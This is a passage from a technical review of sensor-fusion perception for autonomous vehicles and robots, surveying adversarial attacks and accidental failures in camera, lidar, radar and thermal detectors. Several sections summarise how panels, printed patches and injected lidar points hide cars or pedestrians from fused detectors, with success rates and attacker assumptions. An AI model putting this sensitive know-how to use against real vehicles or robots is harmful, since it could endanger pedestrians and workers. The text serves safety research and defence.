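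Cao and colleagues suggested that radar might make the attack harder. Zhu, Miao and colleagues then attacked camera, lidar and radar at once with small flat panels (*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, 2024). A panel's colours change the camera image, and its surface adds or blocks lidar points. The panel also reflects radar waves away from the radar, like a tilted mirror.

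A radar detects an object only if the object's echo exceeds a threshold based on the background noise, so the panels only need to weaken the target's echo below that threshold, not cover the whole target. A lower threshold would make the target harder to hide but would cause false alarms from trees, buildings and lamp posts.

In experiments with a real self-driving test vehicle, two panels continuously hid another vehicle from the fused system. Zhu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the system's internals, holds the panels at calculated positions and angles, and can choose the road, the weather and the target. The result shows that three sensors can fail together in conditions that suit the attacker, but not how often they would in other conditions. Hiding a person from radar might be easier, because a person usually returns a weaker echo than a car, but the team designed the attack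 for vehicles.

### Disturbing only the camera

Attacking a fused model can be much simpler if disturbing one sensor is enough. *Sensor Adversarial Traits* tested this on AVOD, which combines camera and lidar features in one network. Small changes to the camera image's pixels, with no change to the lidar data, made AVOD miss 94.17% of 10,920 vehicles it had previously found.

The team also optimised a single patch meant to work on any vehicle, though they tested it only digitally. It hid 64.03% of vehicles, while a patch of random noise in the same place hid none.

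This is surprising because AVOD relies mainly on lidar. The researchers showed this by pairing the lidar data from each of 600 scenes with the camera images from all 600. AVOD still correctly located 91% of the objects in the lidar data, although 19% of the boxes it drew matched no real object. The mismatched images therefore did less harm than slightly altered images of the correct scene. A fused model's average performance with bad camera data is a poor guide to how it will perform when someone has optimised the data to attack it.

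AVOD is an early model and the only one the study tested. *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested six newer camera-lidar models and one camera-only model against two types of patch. One lay on the road and was meant to hide everything near it. The other covered about a ninth of a vehicle's rear and was meant to hide only that vehicle. The table gives the mAP over seven types of road object for the road patch and the vehicle's average confidence score for the vehicle patch.

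| Model | mAP, no patch | mAP, patch on road | Vehicle's score, no patch | Vehicle's score, patch on vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
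| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The paper reports a fall in mAP from 0.824 to 0.353, but only for one model. BEVFusion-MIT also lost more than a third of its accuracy, while the road patch had almost no effect on the other four fusion models.

The patch on the vehicle worked against all six models. It lowered the vehicle's average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156, below the 0.3 threshold for detection. The score fell by 90% for the camera-only model and by 69% to 89% for the fusion models. The lidar data therefore gave the vehicle little protection, even though the patch didn't affect those data.

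Both tests were digital, and each used only one recorded drive. Half the frames were used to optimise the patch and half to test it, so the test frames showed the same street or vehicle as the optimisation frames.

Size and distance also matter. In a driving simulator, a patch half a metre square lowered a vehicle's score to 0.146 at 5 metres and 0.191 at 8 metres, but only to 0.402 at 10 metres and 0.626 at 15. A patch that size would roughly cover a person's torso, but Cheng and colleagues tested it only on a vehicle and against one model, DeepInteraction.

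### Why correct lidar data may not help

Cheng and colleagues explain these failures with a weakest-link argument: a fused model is only as secure as its most vulnerable sensor. In mid fusion, the network mixes camera and lidar features before it decides what is in the scene. In the simplest case, with one feature from each sensor, the fused feature is a weighted sum:

*c* = *w*<sub>cam</sub> × *a* + *w*<sub>lid</sub> × *b*

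Here *a* is the camera feature, *b* is the lidar feature, and training sets the two weights. If an attack changes the camera feature by *Δ*, the fused feature becomes:

*c*′ = *c* + *w*<sub>cam</sub> × *Δ*

Suppose the weights are 0.3 for the camera and 0.7 for lidar, both features equal 1 when a person is present, and the network reports a person if *c* is above 0.5. Normally *c* is 1. If the camera fails and its feature drops to 0, *c* is 0.7 and the network still reports the person. But if a pattern pushes the camera feature to −2, *c* falls to 0.3 × (−2) + 0.7 = 0.1, and the network no longer reports the person, even though the lidar feature is still correct and has more than twice the weight.

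In this simplified network, the later layers receive only the sum, so 0.1 is the same input whether it came from two weak signals or from a strong lidar signal and a corrupted camera signal. A real network has many more features and layers, which give the attacker more ways to influence the result but also allow more ways to keep the sensors' information separate.

The camera often adds little accuracy to these fusion models. On the full nuScenes driving dataset, BEVFusion-PKU reached an mAP of 0.649 when trained with lidar alone and 0.679 with both sensors. DeepInteraction reached 0.692 and 0.699. Adding the camera thus improved ordinary accuracy slightly but also gave attackers a new way to attack the models using only a printer.

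However, four models were vulnerable only when the patch was on the target, while two were also vulnerable to a patch on the road nearby. The researchers attribute this difference to the part of the network that processes the image. The two models vulnerable to the road patch use a transformer, in which a patch can affect objects some distance away. At least three of the others use a convolutional network, which mainly combines neighbouring pixels. When the team retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional network, its sensitive areas were more concentrated on the objects, which supports this explanation.

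The argument also doesn't apply in the same way to late fusion, where the lidar detector's result stays intact and the fusion rule determines the outcome. Some systems can identify disagreements between the two detectors, but Cheng and colleagues point out that these systems still have to select which detector to rely on.

### Disturbing only the lidar

Changing only the lidar data can also fool a fusion model. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, added false lidar points above a car and left the camera image unchanged. They optimised the points against MVX-Net, which attaches image features to lidar points. The attack hid 39% of 100 cars with 20 false points and 99% with 200.

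Both sensors recorded the car correctly, and its own lidar points stayed in the data, but the extra points were enough to make the network miss it. In the removal attacks described earlier, the lidar no longer recorded the person's body.

The tests were simulations, but Yang and colleagues allowed only false points that a laser attack could plausibly produce, with at most one per laser beam and all within a narrow horizontal angle. They tested only cars and one white-box model, and they report no control with unoptimised points, so some of the misses might have occurred with any dense cluster of points above the car's roof.

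False lidar points can also be consistent with the camera image. Khan and colleagues describe an attack of this type, which Hallyburton and colleagues published in 2022 and called a frustum attack. A frustum is the wedge of space that lies behind a box in a camera image. A camera measures direction but not distance, and an object's horizontal position in the image depends only on a ratio:

*u* = *f* × *X* / *Z*

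*X* is the object's distance to the side, *Z* is its distance ahead, and *f* is the focal length. A car 10 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left appears at the same position in the image as a cluster of false points 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left would. If the attacker places the false points inside the wedge behind a real car, the camera image seems to confirm them because it shows a car in that direction. A check that compares only the directions of the two detections won't detect the error.

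The attack by Hallyburton and colleagues didn't require knowledge of the target models' internals. It also worked on Apollo, which combines separate detectors. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the greater weight Apollo gives to lidar results. Separate detectors protect a system only if its fusion rule doesn't give more weight to the detector under attack.

### Camera and radar

Camera-radar fusion has a different weakness, which is that most models depend heavily on the camera. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five such algorithms, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances. They disturbed the camera images in eight ways and the radar data in three, but never both at once.

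The eight camera disturbances were three ordinary kinds of blur, four kinds of motion blur and the distortion from an extra lens in front of the camera. The radar disturbances were wrong distances, missing points and false points. None of these disturbances was optimised against a model, so the study measures how well the algorithms work with poor data, which is an easier test than the ones Cheng and colleagues used.

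The table shows the percentage drop in mAP for the two object detectors at the strongest settings. The camera and radar tests started from different mAP values, so only the relative losses are comparable.

| Disturbance | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: Gaussian blur | 25 | 25 |
| Camera: vertical motion blur | 25 | 25 |
| Camera: lens distortion | 26 | 23 |
| Radar: distances wrong by 200% | 4 | 8 |
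| Radar: 70% of points missing | 3 | 3 |
| Radar: 50% more points, all false | 2 | 7 |

All eight camera disturbances lowered mAP by 21% to 26% at their strongest settings, while the radar disturbances lowered it by at most 8%. Even the mildest vertical motion blur lowered mAP by 20% for RADIANT and 14% for CRN. The difference was greater for distance estimation, where the strongest vertical blur made the average error two to five times as large, while wrong radar distances raised it by only 13% to 21%.

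Zhou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to how the models use radar. A camera image is dense, while radar returns only scattered points. The object detectors usually find candidate objects in the image first, then keep only the radar points that match one. They also give less weight to points that seem unreliable. False radar points therefore often have no effect, but radar also has little chance to reveal a person the camera missed.

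If a model loses only 3% of its accuracy when 70% of the radar points disappear, radar wasn't contributing much, so the small losses under radar disturbance don't show useful redundancy. This matters especially in darkness and fog, where designers expect radar to compensate for the camera.

The asymmetry in the losses partly reflects the settings the team chose, because there is no common scale for comparing a heavily blurred image with a radar that has lost most of its points.

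The losses from the camera disturbances also levelled off at about 25% for every type of blur. The team disturbed only the front camera, one of six on each car in this dataset. If the scores cover all six views, the models may have lost nearly all their performance in the front view and none in the others. The average would then understate the failure in the front view.

### Results for pedestrians

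Cao and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues tested no pedestrians, and Zhou and colleagues report only averages over all object types. The remaining two studies include pedestrians, and in both the attack changed only the camera image.

| Study | Disturbance | Model | Measure | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sensor Adversarial Traits* | Altered pixels, digital | AVOD | Pedestrians and cyclists found | 100% (by definition) | 2.89% |
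| Cheng and colleagues | Road patch, digital | BEVFusion-PKU | Average precision | 0.990 | 0.242 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Road patch, digital | BEVFusion-MIT | Average precision | 0.989 | 0.337 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Road patch, digital | Other four fusion models | Average precision | 0.982–0.989 | Almost unchanged |
| Cheng and colleagues | Road patch, simulator | BEVFusion-PKU | Average precision | 0.457 | 0.184 |
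| Cheng and colleagues | Printed road patch | BEVFusion-PKU | Average score of three people | 0.672 | 0.217 |

Fusion protected pedestrians no better than vehicles. In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, the attack hid 97.11% of 7,585 pedestrians and cyclists, slightly more than the share of vehicles. Of the seven object types Cheng and colleagues tested, detection performance fell most for pedestrians with BEVFusion-MIT and nearly the most with BEVFusion-PKU. In the simulator, the patch also worked on pedestrians who weren't in the data used to optimise it, so the attacker doesn't need to have seen the people before, as long as the place is the same.

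The only physical evidence comes from the printed patch, and it is limited. The team photographed three people on a closed road, with and without the patch, and replaced the front camera's images with these photographs in 30 frames of the driving dataset. The lidar data still came from the original drive, with other people at similar positions. The mismatch probably made little difference, since a flat patch on the road would hardly change the lidar data. With the patch, the three people's average scores were 0.194, 0.219 and 0.237, all below the threshold of 0.3.

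Unlike adversarial clothing, a road patch can hide people who have nothing to do with the attack, but it has to be large and close to the camera. In tests with 3-by-5-metre patches, average precision for pedestrians fell by 48% to 76% when the patch was 7 to 9 metres away. The loss was 17% at 9.5 metres and 1% at 10 metres.

Cheng and colleagues also tried patches directly on two pedestrians in a single image. The pedestrians' scores fell substantially in both models tested, including DeepInteraction, which had resisted the road patch, but the patches were optimised for that image. None of the studies tested a printed garment on a real person against camera-lidar or camera-radar fusion, so the evidence for wearable attacks is much weaker than for visible-thermal fusion.

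### From roads to robots

Little of this research deals with robots. Only seven of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed are about fusion, and two of those involve attacks on satellite positioning. The review deliberately leaves out general robots. Road vehicles use a fairly standard combination of camera, lidar and radar, while robots in factories and homes have very different and sometimes simpler systems. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, covers robots as well as vehicles and lists the fragility of sensor fusion among the challenges that researchers have overlooked.

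The weakest-link argument should apply to robots too, because it depends on how a network mixes features, not where it is used. Object recognition tests by Zheng and colleagues suggest that a robot combining colour and depth in one network could have the same weakness. The attack success rates may not carry over, because they depend on the sensors, the training data and the distance to the person.

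A robot's detector could work better or worse when people are close. Yang and colleagues found that nearby cars were harder to hide than distant ones, because nearby cars return more lidar points. A worker two metres from a robot would also return many points. But a printed patch fills more of the camera image at short range, which made the patches in the simulator more effective.

A fixed robot's camera also faces the same floor all day, which helps an attacker who optimises a patch for one place, as Cheng and colleagues did for a car waiting at a traffic light. No one has yet tested whether a floor pattern could hide a worker from an industrial robot.

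### Tracking and backup sensors

In fusion's defense, many of these tests leave out parts of a working system. Most score single frames, but a vehicle or robot usually also has a tracker, which links detections over time and can keep track of someone through a few missed frames. Production systems may also have overlapping cameras, several lidars or a separate emergency brake. Khan and colleagues count short-term evaluation and limited real-world testing among the main gaps in the field.

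The reply is partly right about the road patch. The patch has almost no effect from 10 metres away, so an approaching car should detect the pedestrians before the patch starts to work, and a tracker might then retain them briefly. Tracking would help less if the car were already stopped next to the patch when someone walked into view, because the tracker would have no earlier detection of that person to use.

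This argument is weaker against attacks that mislead every sensor. Cao and colleagues ran the complete Apollo driving software in a simulator at 30 km/h. The car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs, with both networks missing it in every frame, and stopped in all 100 runs with an ordinary cone. The researchers accept that a separate emergency brake might prevent some crashes, but they cite 2019 tests in which such brakes failed to prevent a crash 60% of the time. Zhu and colleagues' panels also hid their target continuously, not just in single frames.

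A lack of tests is not evidence that production systems are safe. According to Khan and colleagues, researchers who attack a single sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy without showing that it would stop their attack.

A backup that doesn't need to recognise people, such as a rule that stops the robot for anything within a set distance, may be more useful than another detector. In the attacks with the altered cone, the camera patches and the false points above cars, the lidar still measured a solid object in the right place and only the detector failed to report it, so such a rule might still have stopped the robot.

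## How do fused detectors fail when nobody attacks them?

Fused detectors can miss people who show up clearly in one sensor's data, because they learned in training to rely on the other sensor. They also lose accuracy when the images are noisy or blurred, when the two sensors' data don't line up, and when both sensors fail at once. But in ordinary night scenes, they find many more people than a camera alone.

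### Where fusion helps

The benefit at night is large and well documented. In *MSCoTDet*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2024) trained one detector design, Co-DETR, separately on visible and thermal images, then merged the two sets of detections, keeping the higher score for each person. They tested it on FLIR and CVC-14, two sets of paired images recorded from cars. The figures are log-average miss rates in per cent.

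| Input | FLIR, day | FLIR, night | CVC-14, day | CVC-14, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 23.23 | 33.18 | 31.55 | 40.10 |
| Thermal only | 21.56 | 15.84 | 43.24 | 33.44 |
| Late fusion | 17.31 | 11.68 | 18.33 | 18.86 |

The design was the same throughout, so the differences come from the sensors and from combining them. At night, fusion reduced the camera's miss rate by about two-thirds on FLIR and by more than half on CVC-14. It also outperformed either sensor alone during the day.

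Some published comparisons exaggerate the benefit of fusion. Zhou, Chen and Cao (2020), in *Improving Multispectral Pedestrian Detection by Addressing Modality Imbalance Problems*, list a night-time miss rate on CVC-14 of 71.4% for a camera-only Faster R-CNN and 13.5% for their own fused model, MBNet. But MBNet is also a better detector, so fusion doesn't account for the whole difference. An older fused model in the same comparison had a miss rate of 34.4%.

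Much of the improvement at night also comes from the thermal image alone. In *Domain Adaptive Pedestrian Detection in Thermal Images*, two identical Faster R-CNN models, neither using fusion, had night-time miss rates on KAIST of 80.56% with colour images and 44.88% with thermal images. On FLIR, too, replacing colour images with thermal ones helped more than adding the colour images back.

### People whom only the camera can see

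In standard visible-thermal datasets, nearly every labelled person shows up in the thermal image. The visible camera usually shows them too by day, but often doesn't at night. A network can therefore do well in training by learning that a region with no heat signature contains no person. This is an example of modality bias, in which a fused model relies on one sensor because that sensor predicted the label in training.

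In *Causal Mode Multiplexer*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024) searched the KAIST, CVC-14 and FLIR datasets for daytime images in which something blocked a person's heat, and found none. They then made a test set of 1,000 such image pairs, called ROTX-MP. Of these, 737 show people behind glass, which blocks long-wave infrared, and 263 show people in heat-insulating clothing, such as firefighters' gear. The clothing scenes also include people dressed normally, for comparison.

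The team trained several fused detectors on the standard datasets and tested them on ROTX-MP. The first column of figures gives their miss rates on ordinary KAIST images (lower is better), and the others give average precision on ROTX-MP (higher is better).

| Model | KAIST miss rate | ROTX-MP, trained on KAIST | ROTX-MP, trained on CVC-14 | ROTX-MP, trained on FLIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway Fusion | 13.04 | 36.95 | 8.80 | 13.21 |
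| CFT | 11.60 | 3.64 | 8.58 | 5.28 |
| MBNet | 9.04 | 18.88 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Uncertainty-guided model | 8.67 | 21.69 | 13.36 | 12.23 |
| The same model with a causal correction | 8.54 | 70.44 | 34.96 | 57.09 |

Accuracy on KAIST predicted accuracy on ROTX-MP poorly. CFT did slightly better than Halfway Fusion on KAIST, but its average precision on ROTX-MP was only a tenth of Halfway Fusion's.

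Low scores could also mean that the images are difficult, which a camera-only control helps to check. In their later study, Kim, Chung and colleagues tested a camera-only detector, which scored 54.20 on ROTX-MP after training on FLIR. Late fusion with a separate thermal detector raised this to 58.95. After training on CVC-14, the scores were 31.05 and 44.72 respectively. The colour images therefore contained enough information to find many of these people, and separate detectors preserved it. However, Co-DETR is a stronger detector than most of those in the table, which probably explains part of the difference.

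Late fusion doesn't help if none of the combined detectors works from the camera alone. In the same study, a version of the Bayes-rule method that combined an early-fusion, a mid-fusion and a thermal detector scored only 17.20 after training on FLIR and 16.66 after training on CVC-14. Some mid-fusion models did better, but not consistently. MS-DETR scored 54.77 after training on FLIR but 15.32 after training on CVC-14, so the training data mattered as well as the design.

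Modality bias can also cause false alarms. Kim, Chung and colleagues report that fused models often mistake trees and fire hydrants for people because their heat patterns resemble a person's.

ROTX-MP is a narrow test, with eight volunteers at distances of up to 15 metres and image pairs that the researchers picked by hand from videos. The results show that fused models can miss a clearly visible person, but not how often this happens in daily use. Such misses could matter most where people normally wear protective clothing, such as near furnaces.

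### How the causal correction works

The correction by Kim, Shin and colleagues tries to remove the direct influence of the thermal image when the two images disagree. The network makes three predictions for each candidate region: one from the combined features, one from the colour features alone and one from the thermal features alone. Each prediction has a score for "person" and one for "background". For each label, the network combines the three scores:

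*S* = log( *m* × *r* × *t* )

Here *m* is the score from the combined features, *r* the score from colour and *t* the score from thermal. The detector assigns the label with the higher *S*.

Suppose someone stands behind a window. The combined features give 0.5 to each label. Colour gives 0.9 to "person" and 0.1 to "background", while thermal gives 0.05 to "person" and 0.95 to "background". The product for "person" is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0225, and the product for "background" is larger, at 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the network misses the person.

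The correction first checks whether colour and thermal favour the same label. If they do, the score stays as it is. If they disagree, the network calculates what the score would be if only the thermal input were real and neutral values replaced the other two. It then subtracts this from the original score:

*S*<sub>corrected</sub> = *S*(*m*, *r*, *t*) − *S*(*m*\*, *r*\*, *t*)

The asterisks mark the neutral values. If the same formula produces both scores, *t* cancels out, because subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing. The network then compares 0.45 (0.5 × 0.9) for "person" with 0.05 (0.5 × 0.1) for "background" and detects the person. Thermal information still contributes through the combined features.

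The network applies this rule in both training and use. Training the model normally and subtracting only during testing gave a score of 57.05 on ROTX-MP, but raised the miss rate on KAIST from 8.67% to 27.27%. Always subtracting, in both training and testing, gave a score of 56.45 on ROTX-MP and a miss rate of 12.10% on KAIST. Switching between the two ways of scoring therefore allowed the full method to reach 70.44 on ROTX-MP without losing accuracy on KAIST.

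The correction could do harm at night because it removes direct support from the sensor that works best then. The night-time miss rate rose from 5.05% to 5.93% on KAIST but fell from 11.08% to 7.71% on CVC-14. Kim, Chung and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, add that the subtraction leaves the detector with low confidence scores. Average precision doesn't penalise this, but an installer would probably have to lower the alarm threshold.

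### When one sensor stops working

Modality bias also affects how fused detectors perform when a sensor fails. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning A Robust RGB-Thermal Detector for Extreme Modality Imbalance*, tested fused detectors on KAIST after removing all contrast from one of the two images. The table shows log-average miss rates in per cent for three existing designs.

| Model and time of day | Both images | Colour only | Thermal only |
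|---|---|---|---|
| CMPD, day | 8.77 | 41.55 | 40.96 |
| CMPD, night | 7.31 | 77.66 | 24.35 |
| CPFM, day | 7.09 | 30.72 | 20.52 |
| CPFM, night | 5.61 | 80.90 | 11.24 |
| YOLOX-RGBT, day | 19.41 | 53.54 | 29.79 |
| YOLOX-RGBT, night | 8.70 | 90.25 | 10.62 |

Without the thermal image, the models unsurprisingly had high miss rates at night. The daytime results are more worrying. With good light and intact colour images, the models still had miss rates between 31% and 54%, compared with about 15% for the camera-only detector that Chen and colleagues tested. The comparison is rough because the detectors differ, but it suggests that a fused detector whose thermal camera has failed can do worse than a camera-only detector.

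On FLIR, which also contains cars and bicycles, the loss was greater for people than for cars. Without the thermal image, YOLOX-RGBT's average precision fell from 84.0 to 33.7 for people and from 87.9 to 62.1 for cars. Without the colour image, it fell to 47.8 for people.

A monitoring system could recognise a blank image and switch to a camera-only detector. It would have more trouble noticing that a thermal camera, though working normally, no longer shows the people in front of it.

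### When people are as warm as their surroundings

A thermal image shows a person only if the person's surface looks warmer or colder than the background. A person whose clothes and skin average 30 °C looks bright against a 15 °C wall, nearly disappears against a 30 °C wall, and looks dark against a sunlit 45 °C wall. *Human Detection Based on the Generation of a Background Image* describes this reversal on hot summer days. A detector trained to find people who appear brighter than the background may miss those who appear darker, even when the contrast is strong.

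The clearest measurements come from an older method that finds people by their heat and motion. *Thermal-Infrared Pedestrian ROI Extraction through Thermal and Motion Information Fusion* (2014) reports its F-score, which combines the share of people found with the share of detections that are correct; 1 is perfect. The score stayed above 0.83 in cool and mild conditions but fell sharply above 20 °C, to 0.03 in a sunny sequence at 33 °C. A modern neural network might do better, but even a human observer could hardly distinguish the people in those images, which limits how much a better detector could improve the results.

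A newer study, *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles via Thermal Sensing* (2025), found a smaller loss when detecting deer. Its system was more than 95% accurate in moderate temperatures and 75% to 80% accurate above 32 °C. The false alarm rate rose from below 2% to between 8% and 12%, mostly because of sun-heated rocks. Fur and clothing insulate differently, so these percentages may not apply to people.

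Adding a colour camera to a thermal one should help on a hot day, when the colour image is good, but on a hot night both images are poor. *Illumination and Temperature-Aware Multispectral Networks for Edge-Computing-Enabled Pedestrian Detection* (2021) tested fused detection on KAIST images that were both darker and thermally brighter than average. A fused network that didn't adjust for light or temperature had a miss rate of 39.18% on these images, and taking temperature into account reduced it. The researchers judged warmth from the brightness of the thermal image, so the result can't be linked to a particular air temperature.

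Tian, Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of reducing contrast across the whole thermal image. Halving it raised one fused model's miss rate only from 13.46% to 14.31%, but removing it completely raised the rate to 70.72%. Hot weather is a harder condition than this test, because it can erase the contrast between a person and the wall behind them while the rest of the image keeps its contrast. The heat-lamp tests showed that a very hot object in view can also reduce a person's contrast, because of how the camera equalises the image.

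There is little evidence on how modern fused detectors perform across seasons. In *Realtime Multispectral Pedestrian Detection With Visible and Far-Infrared Under Ambient Temperature Changing*, Okuda, Yoshida and Fujino (2024) point out that few studies consider temperature when they evaluate pedestrian detection. They recorded separate hot, intermediate and cold datasets so they could train a detector in one condition and test it in another.

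### Noisy, blurred and damaged images

Most failures degrade an image without blanking it completely. Lenses go out of focus, rain streaks the picture and thermal pixels die. Shi, Li and He (2026), in *Shifting Focus by Reliability*, simulated ten such problems for colour images and nine for thermal ones. They gave each image in a colour-thermal pair a random problem at a random severity, from barely noticeable to complete failure.

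On the FLIR dataset, the mAP of ICAFusion, a mid-fusion detector, fell from 82.8 on clean images to 40.5 when both the visible and thermal images had problems. On KAIST, where people are the only labelled objects, its log-average miss rate rose from 12.8% to 43.5%. At night it rose from 5.5% to 39.8%.

Other fused detectors did about as badly. The five that the team tested on FLIR scored between 79.6 and 84.4 on clean images and between 38.5 and 45.4 on degraded ones. Late fusion by Bayes' rule scored highest of the five on degraded images and lowest on clean ones.

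These averages depend on the mix of problems the researchers chose, and real cameras spend most of their time in much better condition. They also don't show whether a good image can compensate for a bad one, since both were degraded. A separate test degraded only one image at a time. With a perfect colour image and a moderately blurred and noisy thermal image, ICAFusion scored 35.3. With a perfect thermal image and a moderately dark and rainy colour image, it scored 73.4. The two sets of problems can't be shown to be equally severe, but the difference is consistent with a bias towards the thermal image.

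### A detector that adapts to image quality

Shi, Li and He also developed a two-stage remedy called PG-FM, which leaves the original detector unchanged and adjusts only the layers that combine the two sensors' features.

In the first stage, a small network for each sensor divides the image into a 14 × 14 grid and estimates what is wrong with each cell and how severe the problem is. The researchers trained the networks on images they had damaged themselves, so they knew the correct answers. In use, this stage needs only the two images.

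In the second stage, another network turns these estimates into corrections. In one version, called FiLM, it rescales and shifts the features:

*h*′ = (1 + Δ*γ*) × *h* + Δ*β*

Here *h* is a feature in one of the combining layers, and Δ*γ* and Δ*β* are the corrections for the current image pair. If both are zero, the detector works as before. Training penalises large corrections when the images look clean and relaxes the penalty as image quality drops. A second version, LoRA, makes small changes to the layers' weights instead.

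The LoRA version raised mAP on degraded FLIR images from 40.5 to 61.3, and the FiLM version raised it to 57.7, without reducing accuracy on clean images. On KAIST, the LoRA version lowered the miss rate from 43.5% to 35.8%. It made the detector about 12% slower. The remedy recovered about half the lost accuracy on FLIR, but the detector still missed many people.

Much of the LoRA version's gain came from training on damaged images rather than from adapting to each one. A fixed LoRA correction, the same for every image, scored 57.7. Adapting mattered more for FiLM, whose fixed correction scored only 48.8. It also helped FiLM with problems that weren't in the training data. With strong zoom blur on the colour image, the fixed FiLM correction scored 61.0 and the adaptive one 73.5.

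Giving the worse sensor less weight was not enough. Using the same quality estimates only to weight the two sensors, region by region, gave a score of 47.9. Repairing the images before detection was also less effective in a separate test with damaged colour images, and it took more than 300 milliseconds per image pair, compared with about 2 for the FiLM version.

All these tests used simulated damage. To see whether the remedy helps with natural shift, Shi, Li and He took detectors trained only on FLIR and tested them on three other datasets without retraining or added damage. One was LYNRED-MDS, which Arbez, Matias and colleagues recorded around Grenoble in varied weather and on varied roads, and described in *Descriptor: LYNRED Mobility Dataset Multimodal Detection Subset* (2026). It has two sets of labels, one drawn on the infrared images and one on the colour images. The table gives mAP.

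| Test data | Original detector | With PG-FM |
|---|---|---|
| LYNRED-MDS, infrared labels | 32.2 | 35.9 |
| LYNRED-MDS, colour labels | 29.2 | 34.4 |
| M3FD | 31.4 | 37.0 |
| ATR-UMOD (images from drones) | 19.0 | 35.7 |

The remedy helped on every dataset, but the scores stayed far below the 82.8 that the original detector reached on FLIR. The datasets also differ in viewpoint, types of object and labelling, so image quality explains only part of the drop. A fused detector can therefore do very badly at a new site even if both sensors work properly.

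### When the two images don't line up

Early and mid fusion depend on good registration between the thermal and colour images. If one image is shifted, a person's outline in the thermal image falls next to the same person in the colour image, and the network combines each with background from the other image. Shi, Li and He measured the effect by shifting one image relative to the other without damaging either. The FLIR images are 640 pixels wide, and the figures are mAP.

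| Shift in pixels | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 82.8 | 78.3 | 61.4 | 28.5 | 9.6 |
| With PG-FM | 82.8 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 29.9 | 10.7 |

An 8-pixel shift between the images, little more than 1% of their width, cut the detector's accuracy by about two-thirds. The two-stage remedy barely helped. Each image looked fine on its own, so the first stage found almost nothing wrong and the second made almost no correction.

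Some of the loss may come from misplaced boxes rather than missed objects, but the study doesn't separate the two. If a box has the right size but is off by *d* pixels sideways, and the object is *w* pixels wide, its overlap with the true box is (*w* − *d*) / (*w* + *d*). For a person 24 pixels wide, an error of 8 pixels reduces the overlap to one half, and the benchmark counts the same error on anyone narrower as a miss. A robot that stops for any nearby detection would still stop for a slightly misplaced box.

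Several things can cause such shifts. One is parallax, the difference in viewpoint between two cameras that are not in the same place. If someone aligns the images for objects at distance *z*<sub>0</sub>, an object at distance *z* is off by:

shift = *f* × *b* × (1/*z* − 1/*z*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *f* is the focal length in pixels and *b* is the distance between the cameras. With a focal length of 600 pixels, cameras 5 centimetres apart and images aligned at 5 metres, a person 10 metres away is misaligned by 3 pixels between the two images. At 2 metres the shift is 9 pixels, and at 1 metre it is 24. *Material-Segmented Per-Pixel Emissivity Correction for Thermographic Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a real thermal camera whose built-in colour camera is 6.5 centimetres away. Because of its long focal length, the shift varies by about 40 pixels between 3 and 20 metres.

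Timing errors also matter more at close range. If the second camera takes its picture 50 milliseconds after the first, a person walking sideways at 1.5 metres per second will have moved 7.5 centimetres. With the same focal length, that shifts the person by 4.5 pixels in the image at 10 metres and 22.5 pixels at 2 metres.

Vibration misaligns the images if the cameras take their pictures at different moments or if the shaking loosens a mount. If the cameras are rigidly connected and take their pictures simultaneously, both images move together and stay aligned. A rotation of 1 degree between the cameras shifts objects at any distance by about 10 pixels.

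However, nearby people also look larger, so they can tolerate a larger shift. *AVID* (2026), a dataset of small flying objects, notes that 5 pixels is half the width of a 10-pixel target but a tenth of a 50-pixel one. In the parallax example, a person half a metre wide covers 300 pixels at 1 metre, so the 24-pixel shift is 8% of their width. An arm 10 centimetres wide covers 60 pixels, so the same shift is 40% of its width. Misalignment at close range may therefore be most harmful when only part of a person is in view, such as an arm reaching towards a robot. Shi, Li and He used road scenes, so this still needs testing.

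Shifts of several pixels occur in practice, even after software has aligned the images. *Aligned Radiometric RGB-Thermal Fusion for UAV Facade Anomaly Screening* (2026) compared 70 pairs of landmarks on buildings photographed from drones. The average error after alignment was 3.9 pixels, and 5% of the errors were above 7.4 pixels. The buildings were stationary, so timing errors with walking people would add to these errors.

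Standard benchmarks mostly leave out misalignment between the visible and thermal images. KAIST was recorded with a beam splitter, an optical device that gives both cameras the same view, and the version of FLIR that most researchers use omits badly aligned pairs. *Thermal-Only Crowd Counting with Deployment-Time Privacy Protection* (2026) notes that almost all visible-thermal fusion methods assume perfect or nearly perfect alignment.

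Separate detectors are less sensitive to misalignment because each can find the person in its own image, so misalignment affects only the step that matches their boxes. If the system accepts a detection from either sensor, the worst result is two boxes for one person. If it requires overlapping boxes from both sensors, a large shift can still make it miss someone whom both detectors found.

### When camera and lidar fail together

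The most useful test of accidental failures in camera-lidar fusion is *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which tested six fused detectors on the nuScenes driving dataset with 16 kinds of disturbance at three levels of severity. Each disturbance affected one sensor or both.

For each disturbance, the benchmark reports how much of its normal accuracy a model keeps:

resilience = average score over the three severity levels / score on clean data

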